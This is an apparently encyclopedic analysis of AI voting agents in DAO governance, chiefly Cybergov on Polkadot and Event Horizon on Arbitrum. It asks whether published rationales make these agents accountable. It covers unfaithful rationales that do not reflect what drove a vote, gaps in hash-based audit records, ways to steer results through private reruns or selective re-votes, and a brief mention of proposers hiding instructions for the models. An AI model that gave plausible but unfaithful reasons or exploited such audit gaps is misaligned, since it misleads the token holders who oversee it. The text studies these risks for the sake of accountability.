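# Published reasons for AI votes and whether they improve accountability

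## What voting agents, published reasons and accountability are

A voting agent is an AI system that casts votes for a person or group, called its principal, or decides how the principal will vote. Such systems now take part in decisions about shared funds, software rules and company resolutions. Some publish a rationale with each vote, which is a text giving the reasons for it. Supporters hope that rationales will let principals see what their agents are doing and correct them. That depends on whether anyone reads the rationale and whether it closely reflects how the agent arrived at its vote.

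Low turnout explains part of the interest in voting agents. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI agents that would learn from a user's past actions and vote on the user's behalf, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore is a project with a rival plan, in which people still cast their own votes and cryptography protects their ballots.

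### One vote on Polkadot

In 2025 a user of the Polkadot blockchain, 15aP...pV57, opened referendum 1714 on the "Big Spender" track, which is for large payments from the treasury. The instructions attached to it were faulty, and the proposer directed voters to referendum 1715 instead in *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*. Referendum 1714 stayed open, and Cybergov, a voting agent that puts each proposal to three language models, voted on it. All three models abstained, and Cybergov published each model's rationale.

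The rationale from the model Melchior described the referendum as "a procedural placeholder with a 0 DOT request" (DOT is Polkadot's token) and concluded that voting either way would make no sense. Balthazar's rationale was that the proposal had neither strategic value nor risk. Caspar's was that the proposal was a correction notice, which the model should neither endorse nor reject. A voter commenting on the same page had instead settled on a vote against, because the proposer had asked for one. The referendum failed, with 10 DOT in favour and about 30.73 million against.

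No money depended on this vote, and the three texts are sensible enough. A token holder who reads them learns that the models had registered the correction. She can also disagree with the reasoning, for example if she thinks an agent should help vote down a faulty spending proposal. The texts alone don't show her whether the models wrote them, or whether the models abstained because of the zero request. And they give her no power to do anything about a vote she dislikes.

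### DAOs, delegates and operators

Polkadot's referendums resemble those of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs shared funds or software by votes recorded on or linked to a blockchain. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which members hold governance tokens, anyone with a proposal puts it to the holders, and the most common rule is one token, one vote. A tally like the one above therefore counts tokens, and 30.73 million DOT could belong to thousands of people or to a handful. Some DAOs vote on the blockchain itself, where programs called smart contracts apply the voting rules. Others vote on an ordinary website and record only the result on the blockchain, which costs less but requires members to trust somebody to carry out the result.

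Most token holders rarely vote. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation* (Droll, Kaushik and Messias) cites earlier work in which only 1% of users voted frequently. The standard remedy is delegation, in which a holder keeps her tokens but lends her voting power to a delegate, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system. For example, the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot's development, lent voting power to Cybergov under a programme for delegates.

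Every voting agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and chooses its model, prompts and inputs. Cybergov's is the developer Karim Jedda, who called himself the operator in his application, *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, and added that his personal convictions were irrelevant to how the system would vote. That is only partly true, because an operator who writes the instructions has already decided much of what will count as a reason. Balietti and colleagues worry that nobody can attribute an AI system's decisions to an accountable person or entity. A named operator partly answers this worry. Jedda can explain why he gave a model a certain instruction, but he may know no more than anyone else about why that instruction led to an abstention on a given day.

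Cybergov also uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a fixed procedure, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Jedda explains in *Cybergov V0* that the system hashes the models' inputs and outputs and records a hash on the blockchain alongside the vote. Anyone can later recompute the hash from the published files. If someone had changed one comma in Melchior's rationale after the vote, the two hashes would differ.

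### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, since people often use "accountability" as a compliment for open or fair conduct. Bovens narrowed it so that he could check whether particular European Union bodies were accountable in this sense.

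Several details of Bovens's definition of accountability matter for voting agents. The actor must be obliged to explain itself to a specific forum, so a statement published voluntarily to the world at large does not qualify. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in every case, and Bovens uses that possibility to distinguish accountability from merely providing information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because many forums have no formal power to punish and some of them reward. Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since information can be public without any particular forum examining it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a scholarly book, likewise treats giving reasons as the first of three steps.

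A published rationale supplies only the explanation. On Polkadot, any questioning or consequences depend on arrangements around the text. Jedda lists publishing a rationale among the things delegates must do. A language model can't be questioned after a vote unless someone runs it again, but its operator can take questions, and Jedda opened a public page where people can ask for a new vote. The Web3 Foundation can respond to a bad vote by taking back the voting power it delegated. A token holder who never delegated to Cybergov can only complain or vote the other way.

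A vote on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, shows one form a consequence can take. The Arbitrum Community Pool held voting power on loan, and after it moved to AI agents, delegates voted on a proposal to adjust that power. In *Vertex Delegate Communication Thread*, the delegate Vertex reported voting to cut it to zero because, it said, the pool had strayed so far from its original design that it should start again. Vertex objected to the pool's mandate and did not cite any individual rationale.

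A voting agent might therefore vote well for years without being accountable to anyone, or vote badly despite being accountable. Bovens argues more generally in a later article that accountability in the narrow sense is a property of the arrangement, and that people who study it examine how the arrangement works rather than how well the agent behaves.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguished two kinds of transparency in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009). Transparency in rationale means giving the public the reasons for a decision and the facts behind them. Transparency in process means letting the public watch the decision being made, as when a committee opens its meetings to cameras. Mansbridge thought that representatives could often do better work behind closed doors, where they can change their minds and bargain, provided that they explained themselves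 afterwards. Her argument suits a representative whom voters chose because they had good grounds to think she already shared their aims. Token holders seldom have comparable grounds for trusting a language model, so the case for accepting reasons alone is weaker. Openness also has different drawbacks for a model. Publishing its prompt does not make it less candid, although it may teach proposers which phrases to put in their applications.

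A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. An operator can publish it along with the vote, and it shows more than a summary written afterwards. But it may not provide transparency in process, because it is still output from the model and can leave out something that influenced the decision.

### Three questions about a rationale

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They advised against asking people to judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because such judgments measure only plausibility. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that requiring perfect faithfulness would probably rule out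 every method.

A principal reading a published rationale therefore has to find out whether the record is authentic, whether the reason is faithful, and whether anyone acts on it.

A published record is authentic if its inputs and outputs are those of the run that produced the vote. Readers can't check this from how well the reasons are written. On a test version of Subsquare, a website for Polkadot votes, a Cybergov comment appears many times under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, a post about buying tokens that earn income. The rationales in the comment are about an unrelated AI tool for governance. Someone was probably testing the posting software. Readers can still trace the mismatch because the comment links to the input file, the three models' outputs and a manifest, all filed under proposal 100 on Paseo, Polkadot's test network.

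A record can be authentic even if the reason it gives did not cause the vote. Suppose Melchior abstains on any proposal with a very short text, whatever sum it requests, and the model then explains the abstention by citing the absence of a funding request. Every hash would match, and the proposal would indeed request no funds, but the explanation would misstate what caused the vote. A counterfactual test could expose this by changing one feature of the input and checking whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies. Here the tester would keep the text equally short, change the requested amount from zero to 500,000 DOT, and run the model again. If it still abstained, the absence of a funding request was not the reason for the original vote.

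Suppose a voting agent is a ten-line script that votes against every request above a fixed sum and gives that rule as its reason. The reason is provably faithful. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0* that engineers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, whereas current proof systems cannot do the same for a language model of 13 billion parameters. But the script's published reasons have no effect if none of its principals opens the page where they appear, or if those who do cannot withdraw their votes.

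People can act just as well on a false reason. The team behind *Treasury Guardian v2*, a proposal for a tool to oversee Polkadot's treasury payments, first asked for about 83,600 USDC, a digital dollar, and received written objections to the budget and vague deliverables. It dropped two milestones, cut the request to 60,800 and described the remaining work in more detail. Voters also rejected the new version. If a voting agent had produced the budget objection after settling its vote on other grounds, the team would have given up two milestones to address a concern that had not affected that vote. Human voters can mislead a proposer in the same way.

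### Arguments over requiring reasons

The first argument for requiring rationales is that deciders who must publish a reason have to find one they can defend in public. Bovens observes that accountability works partly by anticipation, before any forum has asked a question. With a voting agent, this discipline falls mainly on the operator. If Jedda's system publishes an absurd rationale, that embarrasses Jedda and may show which instruction needs fixing. He invites outsiders to suggest changes to the prompts. Whether writing out reasons also improves the model's vote probably depends on whether it writes them before or after voting.

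Reasons also give the losing side something to answer. One commenter on Treasury Guardian's revised proposal feared that it would entrench a small group of guardians. The team replied that anyone could become one, and asked which passage had caused the misunderstanding. With only a vote against, neither side would have known what the other thought. Published rationales can also be compared later. The delegate vonFlandern scored the same proposal on five scales and abstained with an overall score of 5.68 out of 10, which matches the average of the five published scores. A proposer who received 4.50 for transparency can compare that score with other applicants' scores, but has to read a longer report to find out the reasons for it.

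However, a careful page of reasons is some evidence that a human delegate spent an evening on the proposal, but it is not evidence of care when it comes from a language model, which can produce a careful-looking page in seconds. Jedda himself blames part of Polkadot's governance overload on how easily people can now generate proposals, and requiring reasons for every vote adds machine-written answers to machine-written requests.

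Opponents can add that a poor safeguard may be worse than none if it makes principals stop checking their agents. Event Horizon, a project that runs AI voters on Arbitrum, announced in *Agentic Governance Initiative* that its agents were "no longer opaque black boxes" because they now gave rationales. At the time, each user could read only her own agent's rationale. Even if all the rationales were public, the announcement would confuse plausibility with faithfulness, since an agent can give plausible explanations and remain as opaque as before. A user who believes the claim may watch her agent less closely than she did when it gave no reasons.

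Somebody also has to read the published reasons. Holders delegate largely because they lack the time to study proposals, and reading rationales takes up some of the time that delegating saves. Polkadot had passed its 1,700th referendum by the time of the vote described above, and three rationales for each referendum would add up to more than 5,000 texts. This is less of a problem if a few specialists read on everyone's behalf. Bovens's forum can be a journalist or an audit office, which exposes a fault and leaves the penalty to a body with the power to impose one. A DAO that relies on such readers has to find them and probably has to pay them.

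## Cybergov, an AI delegate on Polkadot that published its reasons

In February 2024 the Web3 Foundation began lending voting power from its own tokens to outside delegates. Under Web3 Foundation's *Decentralized Voices Program*, candidates had to publish a statement of their political philosophy, and the Foundation expected delegates to vote regularly and explain their votes on sites such as Subsquare. Kusama Guide's *Decentralized Voices Program*, which covers the same scheme on Polkadot's sister network Kusama, warned that the Foundation could review a delegation and revoke it for non-compliance.

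This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because delegates owed their reasons to a body that could impose a consequence. But a foundation can easily catch a delegate who publishes nothing, while catching one who publishes false reasons is much harder. Some voters doubted that the Foundation dealt firmly even with plain mistakes. It collected opinions for a redesign in 2025, and in *The Future of Decentralized Voices* it quoted a complaint that there was "no automatic penalty when a delegate misfires".

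The redesign added a smaller role called DV-Light. The Foundation intended it for three to eight publicly identified individuals, each with about a tenth of a full delegate's voting power, who would vote only on subjects they knew. They would get no pay in advance. *Countdown to August 5* (2025), a last call for applications, mentioned a new "one-delegate-one-human" rule. Two of the five DV-Light places nevertheless went to AI agents. In *DecentralizedVoices*, yay.oi reported on 25 August 2025 that the Foundation had chosen Cybergov and another system, GoverNoun, and would give each 200,000 DOT of voting power on Polkadot and 5,000 KSM on Kusama.

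Full delegates received 2 million DOT and had to vote in at least half of all referendums. Light delegates received 200,000 DOT and had no minimum number of votes, so they could avoid explaining a difficult decision by not voting on it. Their allocation was about 0.65% of the 30.73 million DOT cast against referendum 1714, and one commenter on the redesign complained that a single holder had repeatedly voted with about 18 million. Cybergov could seldom decide a result by itself, so its rationales may have mattered more as advice to other voters than as explanations of its own vote.

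### Three models and a majority rule

Jedda had floated the idea in a post on X, and the Foundation happened to be opening a new round at about the same time. He took the name of the voting system, MAGI-V0, from the anime series Evangelion. Karim Jedda's application gave each of its three language models the same data and a different directive:

- Balthazar, the strategist, was to put Polkadot's long-term growth, market position and network effects first.
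- Caspar, the pragmatist, was to look after the next few months and years, including the treasury's finances and the activity of developers.
- Melchior, the guardian, was to protect security, decentralization and long-term resilience.

The system votes for or against a proposal only if at least two of the three models vote that way. It abstains if all three models differ, or if one votes for and the other two abstain. Jedda described abstention as the default, and wanted the system to abstain whenever a proposal was ambiguous, out of scope or too complex for a confident decision.

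Majority rule makes it harder to say why the system voted as it did. Suppose Balthazar votes against a conference because few developers would attend, and Melchior votes against it because one company would control the guest list. Each rationale explains one model's vote, but the system's own vote has no reason beyond the two-to-one count. The conference organizers would need to persuade only one of the two objectors to end the majority against them. Separate rationales help them see this, whereas a single merged summary would have hidden it.

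### From a proposal to a posted rationale

Jedda built the first version in about 10 to 15 hours and wanted it to need almost no daily attention. *Cybergov V0* describes a program that checks for new proposals every hour. Jedda planned to wait a day or two before collecting each proposal's text, to give proposers time to finish it, but he had not yet turned on the delay when a reader asked about it.

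The program downloads the proposal from Subsquare and stores it. Another language model, which Jedda called neutral, answers simple questions about the text. The program then cleans the text, limits its length, and passes the result to Balthazar, Caspar and Melchior.

Cybergov does not give its models the documents that a proposal links to, because their owners can change or remove them. Jedda wanted the system to abstain when a proposal relied heavily on such links. One reader of his write-up pointed out that the linked documents often contain the budget and detailed milestones. A model's rationale may therefore list details as missing when the proposer supplied them in a linked file. The rationale would be accurate about what the model received but could still mislead a token holder about the proposal.

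The voting run takes place in public. Jedda's server starts the run on a machine belonging to GitHub, a company that hosts software, and sends it only the network name and proposal number. The GitHub machine fetches the public code and the cleaned text, sends the text to the three models, and collects their votes and rationales. The models probably run elsewhere, since the application mentions OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to models from many suppliers.

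Next, the program hashes the inputs and outputs and lists the hashes, along with the code version, in a file called a manifest. It then hashes the manifest and records that hash in GitHub's log of the run and on the blockchain, in the same transaction as the vote. Anyone who finds the vote therefore also finds the hash of the record meant to explain it. Finally, the program posts the rationales as a comment on Subsquare, with links to the files.

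Jedda kept the main account, which held the Foundation's delegation, on a device with no network connection. Cybergov cast votes and signed comments through separate accounts with limited powers. A thief who stole the key to one of these could vote in Cybergov's name but would not control the main account.

One set of rationales comes from a trial on Paseo, Polkadot's test network. The proposal, *AGI achieved on-chain*, consisted of a greeting and a note that someone was trying things out for Cybergov. All three models abstained, and their rationales were later posted in the misplaced comment under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*. Balthazar's rationale was that the proposal lacked the detail needed to assess its strategic value. Melchior's began "For Polkadot to thrive, we must encourage developer activity", praised the experiment, and explained that the model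 abstained because there was no money or action to approve. In Caspar's, the model described itself as "focused on ensuring Polkadot outlives us all" and objected that the plan was vague and had no safeguards.

These two quotations do not match the application, which assigned developer activity and the wish for Polkadot to thrive to Caspar, and outliving everybody to Melchior. Jedda seems to have swapped the two directives when he built the system. A token holder who had read only the application would mistake the guardian's opinion for the pragmatist's, even if every file in the record were genuine. She could find the actual directives in the published prompts.

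Melchior's rationale contains a reason to vote for the proposal (to encourage new tools) and a reason to abstain (there was nothing to approve). The rationale is the reader's only evidence that the second reason decided the vote.

### What the hashes prove

If Jedda edited a rationale later, he could change the manifest to match, but he could not change the manifest's hash on the blockchain, so the edit would still be detectable. The log on GitHub's machines also has a copy of the hash, which he did not write by hand. This is good evidence that the published files are the ones that existed when Cybergov voted, and few human delegates offer similar evidence.

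Jedda wrote that he could still forge the inputs to the models, but that he had no incentive to and could not do it without being seen. However, a reader would discover a forgery only by comparing the input file with the original proposal. If Jedda removed a paragraph about a team's past successes before the models ran, the hash would still match the shortened file. Even a reader who noticed the cut might not know whether Jedda or the proposer had made the change, because proposers can edit their texts after submitting them. Jedda noted that Polkadot had not completely solved this problem.

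The cleaning step needs the same comparison, even if Jedda is honest. It appears to happen on his server, before the public run starts. If the neutral model misread a budget, all three voters would receive the mistake, and the manifest would record it unchanged.

Jedda could also use his keys to cast a vote by hand. Such a vote would either lack a manifest or contradict the published result, and anyone who checked would notice. They would also notice a changed prompt, since the manifest records which version of the code ran. But the hashes do not restrict what he writes in a prompt. He could tell all three models to distrust requests for marketing money, publish the instruction, and have an authentic record of votes that he had largely decided in advance.

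A model can give different answers to the same question, so an operator might rerun it until he gets the answer he wants. Jedda replied that GitHub numbers public runs in sequence, so an unbroken series would indicate that he had not been repeating them to get a particular result. But someone with the code and access to the models could first run them privately, adjusting a prompt until the vote came out as desired, and then start the public run, which would be the only one GitHub recorded.

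Proposers could test their drafts in the same way, by submitting them to a private copy of Cybergov until two of its three models approved. Jedda expected some proposers even to hide instructions to the models in their texts. He had not decided what to do about this when he applied.

The record is even weaker evidence of which model answered. GitHub's log can show which model the program requested, but the supplier could have replaced it with a cheaper or newer version under the same name. Jedda said he still had to work out how to run models on verifiable infrastructure.

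A hash cannot show that a rationale caused a vote. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so its rationale could have influenced its verdict only if the model wrote the rationale first. Even then, researchers who test models by altering their inputs do not take that influence for granted. Neither the application nor the write-up gives the order. Jedda used DSPy, a programming library in which the developer lists the answers that a model must supply, so the place to check is that list in the public code. The comments on Subsquare put the vote above the reason, but that layout does not show which the model wrote first.

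### Changes between the application and the finished system

Jedda had promised a system whose votes anyone could more or less reproduce. The version he built kept the public process but changed or left open several details.

| | Karim's application | *Cybergov V0* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three different open-source models | Three independent models, without names |
| Temperature | Zero or low | No figure |
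| Evidence files | IPFS | Ordinary online storage, with the manifest's hash on the blockchain |
| Information for the models | The proposal, linked material, discussions, and facts such as the DOT price | The proposal's text and its data on the blockchain, without linked documents |

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same input. An auditor with the same open model could then rerun an old vote and expect the same result, although Jedda warned that different hardware might produce small differences. With a closed model, the auditor depends on the supplier to keep the old version available. A low temperature also has a drawback, because it makes the public result easier to predict from private test runs.

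The change of storage had more visible effects. IPFS is a network that finds files by their hashes, so a link to one version of a file can never lead to another. Jedda considered it but decided that it brought its own difficulties. He had also noticed that most of the old proposal documents on IPFS no longer loaded. The storage he chose finds files by location. The links in the trial comment include the network and proposal number but no vote number, so if Cybergov voted again on the same proposal, the new files would appear at the old address.

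Jedda acknowledged that comments would always link to the latest vote, and planned a script to correct the older comments. Until he ran it, a token holder who opened an old comment after a second vote would read one rationale on the page and find a different one in the linked file. If she computed the file's hash, it would not match the one that accompanied the first vote, so an honest re-vote would look the same as tampering. The trial comment's GitHub link has a similar weakness, because it leads to the general page for test runs, where the reader has to find the right run herself.

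The plan included re-votes on request, which Jedda intended for technical faults or cases where the models produced nonsense. Re-votes would also cover a case that a reader of the application had asked about, in which critical information came out after Cybergov had voted.

The operator still has to decide which re-vote requests to grant, which gives him some influence even if he never edits a file. Suppose an AI system would support a proposal in 30% of runs. If the operator accepts every vote in favour and orders one new run after every vote against, the chance of support rises to 51% (1 minus 0.7 × 0.7). Both runs would be public and both rationales authentic, so an observer would have to compare many re-votes to see that they favoured one side.

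### Are three models better than one?

Jedda compared the models to a small jury. He argued that if three independent models each have a better than even chance of reaching a sound judgement, the majority will be right more often than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785.

Suppose each model is independently right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, because any of the three could be the one that errs. The majority is right with probability 0.648, a small gain over 0.6 for three times the work. If each model is right with probability 0.8, the gain is larger, and the majority is right with probability 0.896. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority does worse than a single model, at 0.352.

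Abstentions change the calculation in Jedda's favour. Suppose each model is right on 50% of proposals, wrong on 30%, and abstains on the rest. A single model is then right in 62.5% of the cases where it votes. Under the two-of-three rule, the system votes correctly on 50% of proposals and wrongly on 21.6%, so it is right in about 70% of the cases where it votes. However, it abstains on about 28% of proposals, compared with 20% for a single model.

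All of this assumes that the models err independently, but Cybergov's models all receive the same cleaned text and the same answers from the neutral model, and none receives the linked documents. Different suppliers also train their models on much of the same writing. If the three models always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 60% of the time, no more often than each model alone.

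Shared weaknesses can make the majority less accurate than a single model. In a hypothetical example, half of all proposals are what they appear to be, and each model judges those correctly 90% of the time. The other half are polished requests from teams that will not deliver, and each model judges those correctly only 30% of the time. Each model is therefore right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right on 97.2% of the straightforward proposals and 21.6% of the deceptive ones, or 59.4% overall.

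That example roughly matches Jedda's own assessment. He called the first version a proposal evaluator, meaning that it could judge whether a proposal looked good, which he distinguished from judging whether a team had a chance of delivering. If he was right, the models would tend to fail together on the proposals where a treasury most needs help.

Giving the agents different directives may reduce the overlap in their errors, which is an advantage of the design. It also makes the design less like Condorcet's setting, in which every juror tries to answer the same question. Balthazar might vote for an expensive campaign because it would bring in users, while Melchior might vote against it because it would give one firm too much influence, and both could be right about the facts. The vote then decides how much decentralization to give up for growth, a question Jedda partly settled when he chose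 the three concerns the agents would represent.

Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the rationales. In the Paseo trial, Balthazar's and Caspar's rationales both cited vagueness, correctly, since the proposal was a two-line joke. On a real request, both models could cite vagueness because of one missing attachment. Jedda also tried a proposal to build a forest on the moon, which the models rejected unanimously. This shows that they could vote against their operator, although the case was easy.

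### GoverNoun and its promise to show what influenced it

GoverNoun, the other AI delegate in the cohort, took a different approach to outside opinion. Internoun's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application* described it as "lobbyable", meaning that anyone could submit an argument with evidence for or against a proposal and the system would take it into account. Internoun represented Nouns DAO, an Ethereum group that was already using the system. The application promised detailed reasoning for every vote, permanent storage of all submissions on IPFS, weekly reports, and answers to feedback within 24 hours. Internoun also offered to change votes in response to the community.

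Internoun also promised that the system would show which arguments had influenced its analysis. Storing the arguments safely cannot ensure that this account is faithful. But GoverNoun's design would make a counterfactual test unusually easy, because each argument arrives as a separate item that a tester could remove. The tester would need to run the analysis several times with and without the argument, in case the model's answers vary by chance.

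Open lobbying helps a small developer whom the model has misunderstood, but it helps a large applicant more, because a team asking for a million dollars has the resources to write twenty submissions. Internoun expected the best arguments to prevail over the loudest voices, but the application does not explain how the system would recognize the same argument submitted in twenty wordings. A Polkadot version went online while the system was still being adjusted. It is unclear how often GoverNoun voted there or whether it published a reason each time.

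### How the delegations ended

Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* dates the cohort from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026 and lists twelve delegates, all with delegations now closed. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news service, later reported that the Web3 Foundation had ended the whole programme and several others after reviewing its activities and spending. Cybergov lost its delegation when the scheme ended, and nothing suggests that a bad vote or an unconvincing rationale played a part.

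It is unclear how many referendums Cybergov voted on in those four and a half months, how often it abstained, how many people asked for a new vote, and whether a challenge ever changed a vote. Jedda had said he would consider the project a success if at least one person or group other than the Foundation delegated to it, but it is unclear whether anyone did. No outsider is known to have recomputed the hashes and reported the result, although Jedda provided scripts for doing so.

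The Foundation could withdraw its delegation from Cybergov just as it could from human delegates who published no hashes. The manifests would have helped most in a dispute about what the models had read or written. They can still help in such a dispute, but only if Jedda or somebody else has kept the files, because the blockchain stores only their hashes.

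## Event Horizon's AI voters on Arbitrum and the dispute over their mandate

Unlike Cybergov, which lost its voting power because a foundation closed a programme, Event Horizon lost most of its voting power on Arbitrum because delegates voted to take it back. The vote followed two weeks of public argument over how Event Horizon had used the loaned voting power. That argument is a record of the facts people used to judge a group of voting agents.

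### A loan of 7 million votes

Event Horizon's project began with human voters. Someone who holds $500 of ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, has little reason to study a proposal, because her tokens will not affect the result. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) asked the DAO to lend 7 million ARB from its treasury to a shared pool for one year. Anyone who collected a free pass and met an identity requirement could help direct the pool. The loan would make the pool roughly the 15th largest delegate. Event Horizon also asked for 200,000 ARB to pay for its work, which included reporting twice a year on the number of voters and the participation rate.

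Event Horizon had first proposed a smaller loan of 5 million ARB, released in stages as the pool met most of its targets. One target was for an average of 10% of pass holders to vote on each proposal. The final version dropped the stages, so poor turnout would no longer hold back any of the tokens.

Other controls remained or became stronger during the discussion. In 404 DAO's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, 404 DAO and another delegate, krst, wanted the loan to end after a year unless the DAO voted to continue it. Event Horizon preferred that it continue unless somebody objected, because winning a new vote takes a lot of lobbying, but it agreed to the change. The DAO could also recall the tokens early through a vote on Snapshot, a website for voting off the blockchain. A committee of five could change any of the pool's votes to an abstention. According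 to the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024), the Multisig Support Service (MSS), a group that held funds for the DAO, soon replaced that committee.

Event Horizon copied each Arbitrum proposal to its own site, where pass holders voted on it. Voting there closed 24 hours before Arbitrum's vote did, and all the ARB in Event Horizon's pool then went to the winning option. If 15 people voted, 8 of them could direct the pool's 7 million ARB, including the shares of the 7 who disagreed. Event Horizon expected low turnout to correct itself, because each voter's share grows as others stay away, from about 47,000 ARB with 150 voters to about 467,000 with 15.

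The delegate cp0x voted against the plan, partly because Event Horizon could decide whom to admit to its electorate. Event Horizon replied that it did not and could not control who voted.

### From 15 people to hundreds of agents

Few pass holders voted. Event Horizon (2024) reported an average of 15.2 voters on five proposals in October and about 18 per proposal in December. It had issued 610 passes by then, so turnout was about 3%, compared with the 10% in the first draft. In its half-year report, *The mission*, Event Horizon put the average for the first six months at 10 to 15 voters and admitted that it had estimated "a few thousand".

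A later commentary, *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, puts the target at 2,625 voters. Event Horizon's recollection supports a number of roughly that size, but the proposal the DAO approved contains no voter target. During the later dispute, one delegate complained that the DAO had "never set crisp objectives or KPIs [key performance indicators] at launch."

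Event Horizon concluded that more influence was not enough to make people read forums, attend calls and vote twice on the same proposal. It therefore gave each user an AI agent, which took under two minutes to set up. Users answered a few questions about their preferences, and the agent voted accordingly until they changed them. They could also preview and overrule its votes. Within two weeks the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150. The commentary's figure of 80 to 90 agent votes per proposal fits the first weeks, when Event Horizon reported totals of 90 and 96 on two proposals. Later totals exceeded 200.

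The team argued that 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy would represent a community better than 10 people voting by hand, but the 90% figure was an illustration with no measurement behind it. Event Horizon planned to ask users after votes whether their agents had represented them, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. But an agent keeps voting even if its user has forgotten about it. Event Horizon acknowledged in a later update that some users had complained about having to give their agents overly specific instructions.

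Cheating was another reason for the change. Shortly before the announcement, someone apparently used several identities to sway a vote involving about 30 passes. Event Horizon responded by routing every vote through an agent, tracking internet addresses and comparing users' conversations with their agents. It reserved the right to freeze suspicious groups of agents, and described access to the pool as "a free privilege and not a right". These were reasonable steps against fraud, but they also gave the operator the control over its electorate that cp0x had warned about and that Event Horizon had said was impossible.

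### What the agents published

While each agent's rationales were still visible only to its user, Event Horizon posted summaries for the rest of the DAO in its forum thread. According to the summary for a plan to fund events called Growth Circles, 78 votes favoured the plan because it would build a support network for young projects, and 12 opposed it because it would do little for the token's value in the near term. An organizer could learn from this summary, but nobody outside Event Horizon could compare it with the 90 rationales behind it.

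Two other summaries suggest that somebody should have made the comparison. One, on a grant programme divided by subject area, counted 79 votes in favour and 17 against, and concluded that supporters valued the programme for building "a sustainable support network". That phrase describes the Growth Circles much better than a grant programme, and the main objection also closely matches the one to the Growth Circles. Event Horizon may have mixed up the rationales for the two proposals, or the agents may have given nearly the same reasons for both. The summary also mentions "forced votes" issued on outside instruction, without saying who gave it.

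The second case is a plan to diversify the treasury, which the pool voted against. The summary covers nine voters, some of whom gave more than one reason. It lists nine mentions of reasons for the plan and only two reasons against it, each given by one voter, so at least seven of the nine gave no reason against the plan. Other members may have voted against it without giving reasons. A veto by the MSS would not explain the result, because a veto produced an abstention. The small number of voters suggests that people cast most of these votes themselves. Since October 2024, Event Horizon had let them choose an AI-written reason or write their own, and a hurried voter might well click the first acceptable one.

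Event Horizon also published reasons before some votes. For a proposal to lower Arbitrum's quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid decision, it reported that 178 of 191 voters were in favour and added a debate between two characters, Alice and Bob. It then scored each side's conviction, raising the opponents' score from 60 to 80 because amendments had met many of their concerns. That increase makes sense only if the score had changed from measuring opposition to measuring support. No critic of the pool is known to have cited this report or the two doubtful summaries.

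### Three options in May 2025

The challenge came from L2BEAT, a research group that votes as a delegate and to which krst belonged. It had supported the original loan. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* objected that the pool had not brought in many community members and had moved to AI agents, which the original proposal did not cover. L2BEAT thought the move was promising but wanted the DAO to approve it. Delegates could choose among three options:

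- Option A accepted the change and left the pool with 7 million ARB.
- Option B accepted the change and cut the pool to 100,000 ARB.
- Option C closed the experiment and returned all the ARB to the treasury.

The main argument for Option A was that it would keep 7 million reliable votes in use, and it had little to do with Event Horizon's performance. Arbitrum required 5% of votable tokens to take part before it could change its constitution, and proposals were having difficulty reaching that threshold. The Arbitrum Foundation wanted to lower it to 4.5%. The delegate JoJo calculated that losing the 7 million votes would cancel "a good quarter" of the benefit of lowering it. JoJo disliked the move to agents but initially supported Option A to keep those tokens voting.

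Brook of TiD Research answered that in most past constitutional votes, 7 million ARB had not determined whether the quorum was met. The quorum argument is also flawed in principle. A quorum is supposed to show that enough holders care about a decision, but if the treasury lends tokens to a pool that always votes, it can meet the quorum without any more holders taking an interest. JoJo eventually decided that the two issues should be kept separate and voted for Option B, according to *June 2025 voting* (2025).

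Supporters of Option B wanted the experiment to continue at a size that could do little harm. GFX Labs (2025) recommended it because Event Horizon had not met its goal of bringing in small voters, and because 7 million ARB was too much for a speculative use. Areta also thought the mandate had changed, but preferred 100,000 ARB to nothing, partly because of the quorum. The quorum is a weak reason, since 100,000 ARB is one seventieth of the original loan. Several delegates wanted an option of 500,000 or 1 million ARB, and some voted for Option A because the ballot offered nothing in between.

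Those who wanted to close the pool cared most about precedent. Curia argued that the project no longer matched the purpose the DAO had approved. FranklinDAO objected that Options A and B would reward the change of mandate, and suggested lending the tokens to delegates with good participation records instead. Event Horizon maintained that its mission had always been to increase the number of voters, and that users could still vote manually by instructing their agents. The original proposal emphasizes participation, but it also describes a pool guided by the thinking of "hundreds of individual voter pass holders". A person who answers a questionnaire once contributes some preferences but much less thought about each proposal.

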